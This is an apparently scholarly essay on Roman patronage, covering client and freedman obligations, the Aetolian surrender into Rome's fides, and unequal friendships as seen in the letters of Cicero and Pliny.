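The fullest list of duties is in the *Roman Antiquities* of Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek who arrived in Rome in 30 BC, lived there for 22 years and finished his history in 7 BC (Balsdon, *Dionysius on Romulus*, 1971). Dionysius credits the system to Romulus, Rome's legendary founder. He writes that Romulus reserved the priesthoods, magistracies and courts for the patricians, the hereditary nobility, and left farming, herding and the trades to the plebeians. In this account, Romulus also put the plebeians under patrician protection but let each plebeian choose his own patron.

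The patron had to explain the law to his clients, who did not know it. He looked after their money and contracts as a father would for his sons, whether they were in Rome or away. He sued on their behalf when someone wronged them and defended them when someone sued them.

The clients' duties were mostly financial. They helped provide a dowry for the patron's daughter if he could not afford one, and they ransomed him or his children from an enemy. They paid his losses in private lawsuits and his fines to the state, and they shared the costs of his public offices. Dionysius says they gave this money out of gratitude, not as a loan.

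A poor farmer could not have ransomed a nobleman on his own, so the list makes sense only for a patron with many clients who each paid a little, or with a few prosperous ones. The legal help was also less generous than it looks, because the patron's own class controlled the knowledge that the client lacked. According to Roman tradition, the priests kept the set wording for lawsuits secret until 304 BC, when Gnaeus Flavius, a freedman's son, published it.

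Dionysius then says that it was impious and unlawful for a patron and his client to accuse each other in court, testify or vote against each other, or side with each other's enemies. Anyone convicted was guilty of treason, and any citizen could kill him as an offering to the Jupiter of the underworld. This is the curse that the Twelve Tables laid on a patron who defrauded his client, but Dionysius applies it to clients as well, and to disloyalty rather than fraud. The tie passed from father to son on both sides, so a man might owe these duties to the descendant of a patron his great-grandfather had chosen.

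About a century later Plutarch, in chapter 13 of his *Life of Romulus*, told a milder version of the same story. In it, patrons advise their clients, speak for them in court and are their "counsellors and friends in all things". Clients help with dowries and debts only when the patron is poor, and Plutarch adds that later generations thought it disgraceful for great men to take money from humble ones. He mentions no death penalty, and says that no law or magistrate could compel a patron or client to testify against the other. This is a weaker protection than a ban, since either could still choose to testify.

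### Doubts about Dionysius

Romulus was almost certainly invented, and Greek and Roman writers commonly credited a city's institutions to its supposed founder. Balsdon describes the Romulus of these chapters as a Greek-style lawgiver, responsible for nearly everything fundamental in Roman life. Joubert (2000), in *Dionysius of Halicarnassus and the origin of patronage*, calls the harmony between rich patrons and their clients anachronistic and connects it with the growing idealisation of patronage under Augustus. He still values the account as evidence of how people close to power used patronage for ideological ends.

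Dionysius was trying to persuade Greek readers who lived under Roman rule. He says that the early Athenians and Thessalians, unlike Roman patrons, treated their dependants like bought slaves, and that allied and conquered cities also had patrons at Rome. He claims that these ties let Romans settle their quarrels without bloodshed for 630 years, until Gaius Gracchus became tribune, but he leaves out the killing of Gaius's brother Tiberius ten years earlier. In *The Enemy's Brides*, Poletti (2021) finds a similar purpose in Dionysius's version of the abduction of the Sabine women, which makes Romulus and the senate the real protagonists and shows off the political wisdom of Rome's ruling class.

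Some scholars went further and argued that Dionysius copied these chapters from a lost political pamphlet. They disagreed about whether it dated from the time of Sulla, Caesar or Augustus. Balsdon is sceptical about some of the evidence. One scholar had claimed that the future emperor Augustus consecrated his house on the supposed site of Romulus's hut, and Balsdon replies that nothing supports this. The basic story is in any case older than Augustus's reign, since Cicero wrote in *De re publica* (*On the Republic*), in the late 50s BC, that Romulus had divided the common people among the leading men as their clients.

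The harmony is the least believable part of Dionysius's account. Lawmakers probably cursed dishonest patrons because people had complained of them. Livy, a Roman historian writing at the same time as Dionysius, says that the angry plebs once boycotted an election and that the patricians and their clients chose the consuls without them. Many plebeians were therefore not clients. The rule about testimony has better support, because the elder Cato refers to it in the second century BC and a Roman court accepted it in a trial of about 115 BC.

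### Clients before relatives

Cato's remark survives because Aulus Gellius copied it in *Noctes Atticae* (*Attic Nights*, translated by John Rolfe in 1927) while discussing whom a man should help first when he cannot help everyone. Gellius had heard some elderly Romans of high rank debate the question. They disagreed about parts of it but readily accepted that parents came first, then wards (orphans in a man's guardianship), then clients, then guests, and finally relatives by blood or marriage.

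Cato gave his version in a speech against a man named Lentulus. He said that Romans testified for a client against their own relatives, and that nobody testified against a client. He put fathers first in honour and patrons next. Masurius Sabinus, a jurist of the early first century AD, ranked guests above clients but still put both ahead of blood relations. Julius Caesar, speaking in court for the Bithynians of Asia Minor, said that he could not forsake clients without "the height of disgrace" and had to help them even against his kinsmen.

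In principle, a client had a stronger claim on a great man's help than the great man's cousin did. The speakers were all patrons, however, and both Cato and Caesar had reasons to make the duty sound sacred, since Cato was attacking an opponent and Caesar was explaining why he had taken a case. Neither mentions any penalty except disgrace, but disgrace could still harm a senator. Cato was speaking before the censors, the magistrates who reviewed senators' conduct and could expel them from the Senate. Expulsion was probably the most realistic threat to a patron who betrayed a client.

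A statute of the late 120s BC on extortion by Roman officials, which partly survives on bronze, shows that lawmakers also took the tie seriously. A praetor (a senior magistrate in charge of courts) found an advocate for any complainant who asked for one, but he could not choose a man who stood in the *fides* of the accused or whose ancestors had done so. Lawmakers assumed that such a man could not argue honestly against his protector.

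### Herennius and Marius

The accused in the trial of about 115 BC was Gaius Marius, later the most successful general of his time. He came from a family without senators and had already served as tribune, an office without the curule chair, the folding seat that marked the higher magistracies. He then lost the elections for both kinds of aedile on the same day. When he stood for praetor, he came last among the winners, and opponents prosecuted him for bribery. Plutarch says in chapter 5 of his *Life of Marius* that people became suspicious when they saw a servant of Cassius Sabaco, a close friend of Marius, inside the barrier among the voters. Sabaco testified that he had been thirsty and the servant had only brought him water. The next censors expelled Sabaco from the senate, either for lying or for his lack of self-control.

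The prosecution also called Gaius Herennius, who refused to testify because Marius and his parents had been clients of the Herennii. He said that custom did not allow a patron to give evidence against a client and that the law excused patrons from doing so. The jurors accepted this, but Marius contradicted him, saying he had stopped being a client as soon as he won public office. Plutarch corrects Marius, explaining that only an office that carried the curule chair freed a man and his descendants from a patron. Marius was therefore right if he meant the praetorship he had just won, which carried the chair, but wrong if he meant the tribunate. The jury split evenly, so he was acquitted.

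Marius denied the relationship even though it was helping him. The jurors had already excused Herennius, so the denial may have done him no harm. But it fits Cicero's remark that men of standing hated to be called clients, and it shows that a client could leave by a recognised route if he rose high enough, though very few did. Rising this way did not make the old obligations end smoothly. Marius had won the tribunate with the support of Caecilius Metellus, whose family his own had long courted, and as tribune he threatened to have Metellus taken to prison for opposing his bill on voting procedure.

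Marius's bill narrowed the gangways along which Romans walked to cast their votes, which made it harder for powerful men to put pressure on them. Romans had also voted by secret ballot in elections since 139 BC. Even if clients were banned from voting against their patrons, as Dionysius believed, no patron could easily have enforced the ban by then.

### Whether the ban protected the client

The rule about testimony helped a client when his opponent was an outsider. His patron knew his property and his past, and a jury would listen to a senator. If custom kept the patron from testifying for the other side, the client was spared a dangerous witness, as Herennius's refusal showed. The client gave up little in return, because his own evidence against a senator would have carried little weight and he could seldom have forced a senator into court.

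A client's position was much worse if his opponent was his own patron. In Dionysius's account, the patron managed his clients' money and contracts, so he was the person best placed to cheat them, and the ban prevented them from suing him. He could not sue them either, but he did not need to, since he could refuse them a loan or leave them without an advocate. The curse in the Twelve Tables may have been meant to make up for the clients' inability to sue, but we have no record of its use, and it probably frightened few patrons.

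A cheated client's best hope was another powerful man. Clients could have more than one patron, as Marius's family seems to have had, and rivals for office under the Republic wanted followers. Country people were still turning to such protectors in late antiquity, when emperors passed laws against landowners who shielded villagers from tax collectors. But a second patron would help only someone who had something to offer him, and he might want the same payments as the first.

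### Gifts to advocates

The tribune Marcus Cincius passed a law in 204 BC that limited the size of gifts and forbade anyone to take money or a present for pleading a case. Livy has Cato say in a speech that the law was needed because the common people had begun to pay tribute to the senate, as if they were a conquered nation. The speech is largely Livy's composition, but the complaint in it is the same as Plutarch's, that great men were taking money from humble ones.

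The Cincian law set no penalty, and a gift that broke it remained valid once the giver had handed it over. Later jurists also read the law as exempting gifts from freedmen to their patrons. Augustus repeated the ban on advocates' fees in 17 BC and made offenders repay four times the fee. Even so, the historian Tacitus reports that under the emperor Claudius a knight named Samius paid the advocate Suillius 400,000 sesterces, discovered that Suillius was working with the other side, and killed himself in Suillius's house. Senators then demanded that the Cincian law be enforced. Suillius and other advocates protested that men of modest means could not afford to work for nothing, and in AD 47 Claudius allowed fees of up to 10,000 sesterces.

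The Cincian law, which barred advocates from taking payment, was a mixed benefit for a poor client. It protected his savings, at least in principle, but it left him owing his patron gratitude with no fixed limit, when a fee would have settled the debt.

### What a freedman owed

Freedmen were the only dependants whose duties Roman courts enforced in detail. A freedman had no choice about having his former master as a patron. Some freedmen and patrons were fond of each other, as Tiro and Cicero were, but the law applied regardless of affection.

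The general duty was *obsequium*, which meant being obliging if the client was a friend, but was legally enforceable deference if he was a freedman. A freedman could not summon his patron to court without the praetor's permission, and the second-century AD jurist Gaius gives the penalty as 10,000 sesterces. Patrons often also made slaves swear, as a condition of freedom, to supply a fixed number of days' work (*operae*), and could sue for any days not worked. If the freedman died without children, the patron usually had a claim on part of his estate.

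The limits on patrons came gradually. Servius Sulpicius, a jurist and friend of Cicero, recalled that patrons used to make very harsh demands in return for the gift of freedom. In about 118 BC the praetor Rutilius announced that he would enforce only the agreed days of work and, if the parties had arranged it, a partnership in the freedman's property if he failed in *obsequium*. Jurists of the Empire held that the work had to suit the freedman's age, health and standing and could not be shameful or life-threatening. If he could not feed himself while doing it, the patron had to feed him. Freedmen with two children owed no work unless they were stage performers or had hired themselves out to fight wild animals. Under a law of AD 4, a patron who made a freed slave swear not to marry lost his rights over that person.

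These were real protections, because a freedman could raise them as a defence when his patron sued for work, but he had far less chance when he was the one complaining. The jurist Ulpian, writing in the early third century AD, says that the praetor should not put up with a man who was a slave yesterday and is free today complaining that his former master insulted him or hit him lightly. The praetor should help if the patron had whipped him or wounded him seriously. Ulpian also says that a freedman may not sue his patron for fraud, because losing such a case ruined the defendant's reputation. He extends this rule to freeborn people of low rank, so that a commoner could not sue a respected former consul for fraud. The praetor should instead offer an action worded more tactfully, in terms of good faith. The humbler man could still recover his losses, but he could not accuse his superior of fraud,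 the term the Twelve Tables had used for a patron's wrong against his client.

### The debate on re-enslavement

In AD 56, the senate discussed whether patrons should be able to revoke the freedom of ungrateful former slaves. Tacitus gives the arguments in book 13 of his *Annals*. The consuls did not dare put the proposal to a vote without asking the emperor Nero, who discussed it with a few advisers.

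Those in favour complained that freedmen now treated their patrons as equals and even raised their hands against them. An injured patron could only banish the freedman beyond the hundredth milestone from Rome, to the pleasant coast of Campania. In every other respect the two had the same rights in court. Supporters argued that it would be no hardship for freedmen to keep their freedom by the same obedience that had earned it, and that fear would control those whom kindness had not improved.

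Their opponents answered that a few offenders should be punished for their own crimes and the rest should keep their rights. Freedmen and their descendants filled the voting districts, the staffs of magistrates and priests, and the city's fire brigades. Most knights and many senators had ancestors who had been slaves. Masters who wanted to be able to change their minds could free a slave informally, which left him with fewer rights until they completed the grant. The opponents argued that masters should take their time before granting full freedom, since they could not take it back.

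Nero accepted this view and told the senate to consider accusations against freedmen one by one, leaving the rights of freedmen in general alone. Individual freedmen could still be re-enslaved. Claudius had already done this to some who were ungrateful, and a later emperor, Commodus, ordered that a freedman who beat his patron or abandoned him in poverty or illness should return to the patron's power, and that the authorities should sell him if he did not improve. The emperor's friendship, however, could override a patron's claims. Soon after the debate, Tacitus adds, Nero's favourite actor Paris, a freedman of Nero's aunt Domitia, obtained a ruling that he had been born free. Tacitus thought the ruling discreditable to Nero, who had ordered it.

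Seneca was one of Nero's advisers at the time, though Tacitus does not record his opinion. In *On Benefits*, Seneca rejects lawsuits for ingratitude altogether, because a favour that the giver can sue over is no better than a loan. This is a good objection to the whole system of *obsequium*, since a freedman who showed respect because the law required it gave his patron no evidence of gratitude.

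### Entering into Rome's faith

Romans said that a defeated enemy entered their *fides*, as a client entered his patron's. The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, tells how some Greeks misunderstood the phrase.

The Aetolians, a league of communities in central Greece, had sided with King Antiochus III of Syria against Rome. In 191 BC the Romans drove him out of Greece and captured the town of Heraclea. Aetolian envoys asked the consul Manius Acilius Glabrio for peace, but he was too busy with the booty to deal with them, so he gave them a ten-day truce and sent them to his officer Lucius Valerius Flaccus. They began by listing the kindnesses the Aetolians had once done for Rome. Flaccus told them that these no longer counted, since the Aetolians had ended the friendship, and that they should simply beg for pardon. So they decided to commit themselves to the "faith"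 of the Romans, expecting the word to earn them more complete mercy, but Polybius explains that to the Romans the phrase meant unconditional surrender.

Their leader, Phaeneas, delivered the message. Glabrio checked that he meant it, then ordered the Aetolians to stay out of Asia and hand over several allies, including the king of the Athamanians. Phaeneas protested that this was "neither just nor Greek". Glabrio replied that he could put them all in chains if he liked, and had a chain and iron collars brought in. His officers persuaded him to respect the men's position as ambassadors, and he granted another ten days. When the terms became known in Aetolia, people were so angry that nobody would attend an assembly to discuss them, and the war went on.

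Historians disagree about whether this was a misunderstanding. Erich Gruen, whose case Moreno Leoni sets out in *The Failure of the Aetolian Deditio as a Didactic Cultural Clash*, argued that Roman *fides* and Greek *pistis* meant much the same thing. Phaeneas had heard a Roman general explain Roman *fides* some years earlier, and Polybius describes gentle treatment of other Greeks who put themselves in Rome's hands. Gruen blamed the scene on Glabrio, who was hot-tempered and wanted a triumphant end to his campaign. Moreno Leoni replies that most of the Greek inscriptions Gruen relied on use *pistis* for loyalty or royal kindness and have nothing to do with surrender. He adds that Greeks of the period knew little about Roman institutions. A Rhodian inscription, for example, describes Roman envoys as having "full powers", a Greek type of appointment that the Republic did not use.

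Moreno Leoni's case is stronger on what the Aetolians knew, although he concedes that one letter from an official of Antiochus to a city in Asia Minor resembles the Roman formula and promises mild treatment. Gruen's examples of mercy do not contradict Polybius, because Rome could be merciful to people in its *fides* without owing them mercy. In practice, *fides* placed a moral expectation on the stronger party but gave the weaker party no terms to appeal to. A client in Rome was safer than a defeated enemy, since his patron had neighbours, rivals and censors who might hold a betrayal against him. But the client, too, had put himself in someone else's power without a contract.

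Patronage could also begin with a surrender. Cicero writes in *De officiis* that by ancestral custom Roman generals who received a conquered people into their *fides* became its patrons. The descendants of Marcellus, who captured Syracuse in 212 BC, were patrons of the Sicilians for generations. The Aetolians instead fought on and made peace in 189 BC on written terms, which required them to pay Rome a fixed sum in silver and uphold "the empire and majesty of the Roman people".

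## Letters between unequal friends

Few Romans ever took a friend to court, so most unequal friendships depended on how the two sides treated each other from month to month. Letters are the best evidence of that treatment. About 900 survive from Cicero's correspondence, dating from 68 to 43 BC. The younger Pliny left nine books of letters to friends and relatives, and a tenth containing his correspondence with the emperor Trajan. Historians have used both collections to debate whether *amicitia* was an exchange of favours expressed in affectionate language, or affection that could extend to people of lower rank.

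### Affection or exchange

In 1949 the historian Lily Ross Taylor called *amicitia* (friendship) the "good old word for party politics". Rollinger quotes the phrase to show how far scholars once took the political reading. On this reading, a senator's friends were mainly his allies and followers. Peter Brunt, in an essay first published in 1965, objected that Romans kept friends on both sides of political quarrels, and that the word covered everything from lifelong intimacy to ordinary courtesy between gentlemen. According to Rollinger, most historians now accept Brunt's doubts about the political force of friendship.

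Brunt wrote mainly about senators and knights. Saller was concerned with ties in which one man had far more power, and he thought it misleading to call them "friendship". In a passage Konstan quotes, Saller says that the English word has egalitarian overtones, whereas status-conscious Romans called some of their inferiors *amici* as a courtesy while remaining aware of everyone's social standing.

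Konstan replies that *amicus* never lost its sense of someone bound to another by affection and choice. A humble man who called a great one his friend may have been using a polite word for "benefactor" or claiming a real bond, and Konstan thinks nobody can remove this ambiguity. He accepts that rich and poor both exploited friendships for gain, but calls this an abuse of friendship, not its essence.

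The code of manners that White describes does not settle the dispute, because people can follow it whether or not they like each other. Saller's conditions also leave room for affection. The most useful letters are therefore those written when affection and self-interest would have led the writer to do different things. A man who cared only about a return would drop a friend who had become useless or dangerous. If he wrote warmly only when he needed something, he probably felt less than he claimed.

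### Letters of recommendation

A Roman governor judged lawsuits and had posts to give away, so people with business in his province wanted an introduction to him. Book 13 of Cicero's letters to his friends (*Ad Familiares*) contains nearly eighty letters, almost all recommending people, including senators, businessmen, Greek intellectuals and freedmen.

In letter 13.70 Cicero tells Publius Servilius, the governor of Asia, that many people want recommendations to him because his goodwill towards Cicero is well known. Cicero says he sometimes writes them for anyone who asks, but usually only for people close to him. He then recommends Menander, the freedman of his friend Ampius Balbus, as an honest and modest man whom both he and Balbus think well of. Menander gets the letter mainly because his patron is Cicero's friend, and its value depends on Servilius being Cicero's friend as well.

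Some introductions were even less personal. In letter 13.6 Cicero writes to Valerius Orca, the governor of Africa, about the friends Publius Cuspius had made there while managing a company's affairs. Cicero explains at length why he supports them, but says that in future he will only put an agreed mark on his letters and add that the man is one of Cuspius's friends. A provincial who had never met Cicero could thus obtain a governor's favour through him.

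Rollinger shows how hard it was to refuse to write a letter of recommendation. Cicero decided to break off correspondence with Antonius Hybrida, his former colleague as consul, but continued to send him recommendations. He was on very bad terms with Bibulus, the governor of Syria, but still wrote to him when a man named Sallustius asked, even though Sallustius probably already served on Bibulus's staff. Cicero sent the letter to Sallustius and told him to do what he liked with it.

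Rollinger knows of only one clear refusal. When Cicero was governor of Cilicia, Brutus, later one of Caesar's killers, asked him to appoint an agent named Scaptius as a prefect, so that Scaptius could collect debts from the local cities. Scaptius had held such a post before and had used cavalry to shut the councillors of Salamis, in Cyprus, inside their council house until five of them starved to death. Cicero refused because he had announced that he would not give these posts to men doing business in his province. He readily appointed Brutus's agents where the cities of his own province were not at risk.

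Book 13 mostly supports Saller. Cicero writes in similar terms about men he loved and men he barely knew, and he treats access to a governor as something he can get from one friend for another. Rollinger also finds almost no evidence that a recommendation ever failed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the humbler man benefited. Book 13 contains Cicero's requests but few of the replies, and a governor who intended to do nothing had no reason to say so in writing.

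### Trebatius in Gaul

*Cicero's Letters to his Friends, Book 7*, in Evelyn Shuckburgh's translation, lets historians follow one recommendation for more than a year. It includes the letter that Cicero sent to Caesar in 54 BC on behalf of a young lawyer, Gaius Trebatius Testa, and seventeen letters to Trebatius, thirteen of them written while Trebatius was with Caesar in Gaul.

Cicero had promised to advance Trebatius and meant to take him on a posting of his own. When the posting looked doubtful, he began promising Trebatius Caesar's generosity as freely as his own. He was talking about Trebatius to Balbus, Caesar's agent, when a letter arrived in which Caesar joked about making another of Cicero's protégés king of Gaul and asked him to send someone else to promote. Cicero sent Trebatius. In his letter to Caesar, Cicero calls him his second self and guarantees that no man is better or more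 modest than Trebatius. He asks for no particular office, only for Caesar's goodwill, and says he is passing Trebatius from his own hand to Caesar's.

Cicero was a lesser friend in this exchange too, because Caesar commanded an army. Caesar wanted the support of Rome's leading orator and could easily please him by finding a place for a lawyer.

Trebatius disliked camp life and expected quick results. Cicero scolded him for behaving as though he had brought his commander "a bill of exchange, and not a letter of recommendation", and for wanting to collect his money and go home. A bill would have entitled him to a fixed sum, but with a recommendation he could only hope that Caesar would notice him, and Caesar wrote courteously that he had been too busy to see much of him. Cicero could do little to hurry Caesar. At first he added what he called a "statutory appendix" about Trebatius to all his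 letters to Caesar and Balbus. Later he stopped for a while, so as not to seem to doubt Caesar's kindness.

In the letter about the bill of exchange, Cicero also explains why he took so much trouble. Trebatius had given himself to Cicero's friendship and protection from his earliest manhood, so Cicero thought it his duty to keep him from harm and advance his fortunes. The Latin word for "protection" here is *fides*, which Romans used of clients. This is strong evidence for Saller, since Cicero derives his duty from friendship and protection together.

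Other letters suggest real fondness. Cicero told Trebatius to come home if he was not making money in Gaul, and said that one conversation between them would be worth more than all the camps at Samarobriva, now Amiens. His motives were mixed, since he also warned that a lawyer who stayed away too long without profit would make a good character for a farce. When Trebatius settled down in Gaul, Cicero wrote that his friend's discontent used to annoy him, but that he was now hurt that Trebatius could enjoy anything without him. Cicero describes the teasing as Trebatius's style as much as his own.

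Trebatius benefited from his time in Gaul. Caesar consulted him on law, and Balbus assured Cicero that he would be rich. This was despite his turning down the post of military tribune, whose duties Caesar would have excused him from. In Gaul he also met Gaius Matius, who became a lifelong friend. He was later one of Rome's leading jurists, and the emperor Augustus asked for his opinion.

But Trebatius had some standing to begin with. He owned a house and land at Velia that had belonged to his father, and he was himself patron of the small town of Ulubrae. While Trebatius was in Gaul, Cicero looked after the town for him, and joked that the frogs in the nearby marshes had turned out to honour him. Cicero rebuffed a man of less account, Gnaeus Octavius, who kept inviting him to dinner because he knew that Cicero and Trebatius were close. Cicero answered by asking him who he was.

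By the summer of 44 BC the two men were much closer to equal. Cicero asked Trebatius to help a friend with a disputed will and to look after his affairs while he was away. On a voyage south he wrote a version of Aristotle's *Topics*, a work on methods of argument, because Trebatius had once asked him for it. In another letter he says that Trebatius had jeered at him over their wine for calling a point of law disputed. Cicero went home late and rather drunk, found the passage, and had it copied out to prove that three famous jurists took the view Trebatius had said nobody held. He added that he agreed with Trebatius anyway. Konstan cites this letter as evidence that shared tastes bound educated Romans together. It also shows a lesser friend contradicting a former consul to his face and getting only a letter in response.

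### Tiro, slave and freedman

Cicero's secretary Tiro began much lower than Trebatius, as a slave in Cicero's household, and Cicero taught him. Cicero freed him, probably in 53 BC, and Quintus, Cicero's brother, wrote to Cicero from Gaul to congratulate him. In *Letter 16.16* Quintus says that Tiro had not deserved to be a slave, and that he is delighted his brother preferred to have him as "our friend rather than our slave". Quintus used the word "friend" even though Cicero was now legally Tiro's patron and Tiro owed him *obsequium*.

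Most of the other letters to Tiro in *Cicero's Letters to his Friends, Book 16* date from the winter of 50 to 49 BC. Cicero was on his way home from Cilicia and had to leave Tiro at Patrae in Greece because Tiro was too ill to sail. Cicero wrote to him eight times in November, including three times on the 7th. He told Tiro to spare no expense and authorised a friend, Curius, to advance him any sum. He suggested paying the doctor extra to make him keener, and criticised him for giving soup to a patient with weak digestion. He left a horse and a mule for Tiro at Brundisium, where he would land in Italy.

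Cicero admits that he needs his secretary Tiro. He calls Tiro's services countless, at home and in the forum, in Rome and in the province, in private and public business and in his writing. But he repeatedly tells him not to hurry back. He says he wants Tiro to return soon because he misses him, but wants him well because he loves him, and that Tiro's health should come first. Cicero needed a good secretary more than usual at the time, because he wanted the senate to grant him a triumph, the procession that honoured a victorious general, and civil war was approaching. That he still told Tiro to wait is good evidence of affection.

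The inequality remains visible in Cicero's letters to Tiro. Cicero observes that Tiro never had a chance to get strong because he was so anxious not to leave his master without help, so Tiro had evidently worked through earlier illnesses. Cicero also treats Tiro's recovery as another service to him, the most welcome of all, and says he will judge Tiro's regard for him by how well he looks after his health. He meant this kindly, but a sick freedman might have read it as an order. In a later letter he teases Tiro for writing that he was "faithfully" looking after his health, because the adverb properly applies to duties towards other people. Shuckburgh suggests that Tiro did mean such a duty, and was taking care of himself because he owed it to Cicero.

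Tiro worried about how the friendship looked, and he objected to a greeting from Cicero as too familiar for a former consul writing to a freedman. In letter 16.18 Cicero replies that he would gladly have made it warmer, but he agrees to change it to avoid jealousy. Cicero could ignore such talk, as he says he often had, but Tiro would have suffered from it.

Tiro also had some influence in the family. When Cicero's son was a student in Athens and trying to repair a bad reputation, he wrote Tiro a long letter (16.21) full of compliments and promises to reform, and asked him to send a clerk, preferably a Greek. Konstan notes that the young man uses the same polite formulas that nobles used with each other. He presumably hoped that Tiro would speak well of him to his father.

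Tiro outlived Cicero and wrote his biography when Cicero could no longer do anything for him. But Tiro was a freedman whose reputation depended on Cicero's name, so he also had his own reasons to honour it.

### Matius and the dead Caesar

Gaius Matius, a knight, was a close friend of Caesar. After Caesar's murder in March 44 BC, Matius mourned him openly and helped to run the games that Caesar's heir, the future emperor Augustus, held in July in honour of Caesar's victories. Some of Cicero's circle said that Matius was putting a friend before his country. Matius heard that Cicero had been among his critics and complained to Trebatius, who told Cicero. The letters Cicero and Matius then exchanged, probably in August, are in *Cicero’s Letters to his Friends, Book 11*.

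Cicero spends about half of his letter on what Matius had done for him. Matius had persuaded Caesar to value Cicero and had visited Cicero at the outbreak of the civil war. After Cicero's side lost, Matius hurried to Brundisium to sit with him in his despair. He had also encouraged Cicero to write philosophy. Rollinger notes that listing a friend's past services was an elegant way to prepare for further ones, and in 44 BC Cicero had reason to want the goodwill of a man on good terms with both Antony and Caesar's heir.

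Cicero then says he flatly denies the accusation that Matius voted for a certain law. People also object to the games, which Cicero defends as an act of loyalty and kindness. But he adds that a man as learned as Matius will see that there are two sides. If Caesar was a tyrant, as Cicero thinks he was, one can praise Matius for loving a friend even after the friend's death, or one can say that the freedom of one's country should come before a friend's life. Cicero says that he always takes the first line and that others take the second. Shuckburgh's "tyrant" translates *rex*, "king", a hateful word in Roman politics.

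Cicero never directly tells Matius that he is wrong. But he accepts the critics' premise, and in *De officiis*, a few months later, he asks whether someone who kills a tyrant commits a crime if the tyrant was his friend. He answers that the Roman people regard such a killing as the finest of all noble deeds. He had not always defended the games, either. In May he had told his friend Atticus that he disliked the preparations for them and Matius as one of the managers.

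Matius thanks Cicero warmly and defends himself against his critics. He says they argue as if they had already proved that Caesar's death was good for the state, and that he has not reached that height of philosophy. He writes that he followed Caesar in the civil war out of friendship, not political support, and refused to desert him despite disapproving of what was happening. He says he tried to prevent the war, and that after the victory he pressed for mercy and took neither office nor money. He adds that he lost property under one of Caesar's laws on debt, while many of those now celebrating the murder kept their positions thanks to Caesar.

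Matius is angriest about the attempt to stop him grieving. Even slaves, he says, have always been free to feel fear, joy and sorrow as they choose, and the self-proclaimed champions of liberty want to take this away by threats. Caesar never tried to choose Matius's friends, even when he disliked some of them. Matius calls the games a private duty to a dead friend, which he could not refuse when a promising young man asked him. Critics also blame him for calling on Antony, then consul, but he points out that the same people crowd Antony's house to ask for favours.

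Cicero's case against Matius is stronger than he chose to make it, because Matius had helped Caesar politically as well as privately. Cicero says that Matius won his friendship in the 50s partly for Caesar's benefit. The games were political too, since Caesar's heir was using them to claim Caesar's popularity. Matius does not explain how a man who disapproved of a civil war could help its leader without bearing some responsibility for it. But he never claims, as Blossius did about Gracchus, that he would have done whatever his friend asked. He describes staying loyal to a friend while opposing his policy, which Cicero's own rules for friendship do not clearly forbid.

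On the narrower question of grief, Matius has the better argument. His sorrow did not harm the state, and the killers' supporters could not fairly celebrate Caesar's death while forbidding others to mourn it. His letter is also the best evidence for Konstan's view in Cicero's correspondence, because Caesar could no longer reward him and mourning made him enemies. Saller could reply that Caesar's heir was gaining power and would have approved of Matius's loyalty. But Matius says he hoped to retire to Rhodes, and he had been refusing rewards since the years when Caesar had plenty to give. Frank Frost Abbott, in his notes to *Letter XCII*, admires the reply's sincerity and plain style, and thinks Cicero's letter suffers by comparison because it is so obviously a work of art.

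### Pliny's dinners and gifts

Pliny was writing about 150 years later, when friends competed for an emperor's favour instead of votes. In letter 2.6 he tells a younger friend, Avitus, about a dinner at the house of a man he hardly knew. The host served good food to himself and a few guests and cheap scraps to the rest. He divided the wine into three grades, one for himself and Pliny, one for his lesser friends, and one for his and Pliny's freedmen. The guest next to Pliny asked what he did at home. Pliny said that he served everyone the same, because he invited people to dine and not to be ranked. The guest asked if this included freedmen, and Pliny said yes, because at dinner he thought of them as fellow guests. The man said this must be expensive, and Pliny replied that it was not, because he drank what his freedmen drank.

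Pliny drank the same wine as his freedmen, following Cicero's rule that the superior should come down to his friend's level. This cost him nothing and spared the freedmen humiliation, but it did not get them better wine. The story is evidence that other hosts still treated guests according to rank, as Seneca had complained. It is weak evidence of how Pliny's freedmen felt, since he reports his own virtue and quotes none of them.

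In letter 1.19 Pliny offers a much larger gift. Romatius Firmus came from Pliny's home town, Comum, had gone to school with him and sat on the town council, which required a fortune of 100,000 sesterces. A knight needed 400,000. Pliny offers him the missing 300,000, citing their long friendship and the affection between their families. He adds that their friendship guarantees that Firmus will remember the gift. He says he will not even remind Firmus to use his new rank modestly, as a man should when a friend has given it to him, because he knows Firmus will do so unasked.

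Firmus plainly gained, since the money moved him into the second order of Roman society and he did not have to repay it. But he had to behave well for Pliny's sake as long as he held the rank. Cicero's Laelius had said that the giver of a favour should not mention it, yet Pliny published the letter, so his readers knew where Firmus's rank came from. The case meets all three of Saller's conditions. It also fits Konstan's account, because Pliny gave a fortune to an old schoolfriend who had nothing of comparable value to offer.

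In one case in the tenth book, Pliny was both the lesser friend and the greater one. In letter 87 he writes to Trajan about Nymphidius Lupus, a former chief centurion who had been a prefect when Pliny was a military tribune. In Konstan's translation, Pliny says that he then "began to feel a warm affection for him" and that the affection grew as their friendship went on. As governor of Bithynia, on the Black Sea, Pliny had asked Lupus to come out of retirement and advise him, and Lupus had agreed. Pliny now asks the emperor to promote Lupus's son.

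Pliny's letter is a recommendation, and he mentions his affection for Lupus to strengthen his request. But he had known Lupus for about thirty years and had chosen him as an adviser in a difficult post. Lupus gave his time and received a chance for his son, as Saller's model predicts. Affection seems to have mattered too, since Pliny, as governor, could have found a younger adviser, and Lupus, who was old, could have stayed at home.

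### Politeness, editing and lost replies

Letter-writers used the language of love so freely that it is weak evidence of affection by itself. Rollinger's clearest example is a letter Mark Antony wrote early in the civil war to keep Cicero from joining Pompey. Antony claimed that nobody except Caesar was dearer to him, but the two men never liked each other, and Cicero later attacked Antony in a series of speeches. In July 44 BC Cicero asked Gaius Oppius, another of Caesar's close friends, to keep on loving him, then remarked that he said this mostly because people usually did.

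In the same letter, however, Cicero thanks Oppius for honest advice. At the start of the civil war he had asked Oppius whether to join Pompey or stay in Italy. Oppius told him to consider what his position required, which Cicero took as advice to go. Oppius knew that Caesar, his more powerful friend, would have wanted Cicero to stay, but he put honesty above Caesar's wishes.

Konstan warns against treating formulas as signs of insincerity. Romans had no other words for deep affection, so a man who felt it used the same ones. Writing to Atticus, whom he certainly loved, Cicero says that he would not want even the Isles of the Blessed if it meant spending whole days without him, and feels he has to add that this is not flattery. Rollinger draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same use of formulas, and thinks it futile to try to measure the feeling in Cicero's friendships, apart from those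 with Atticus and one or two others. Rollinger is right about letters that contain only compliments, but a man's actions can be better evidence of his feelings. Matius's refusal to abandon Caesar's memory, for example, is hard to explain as mere politeness.

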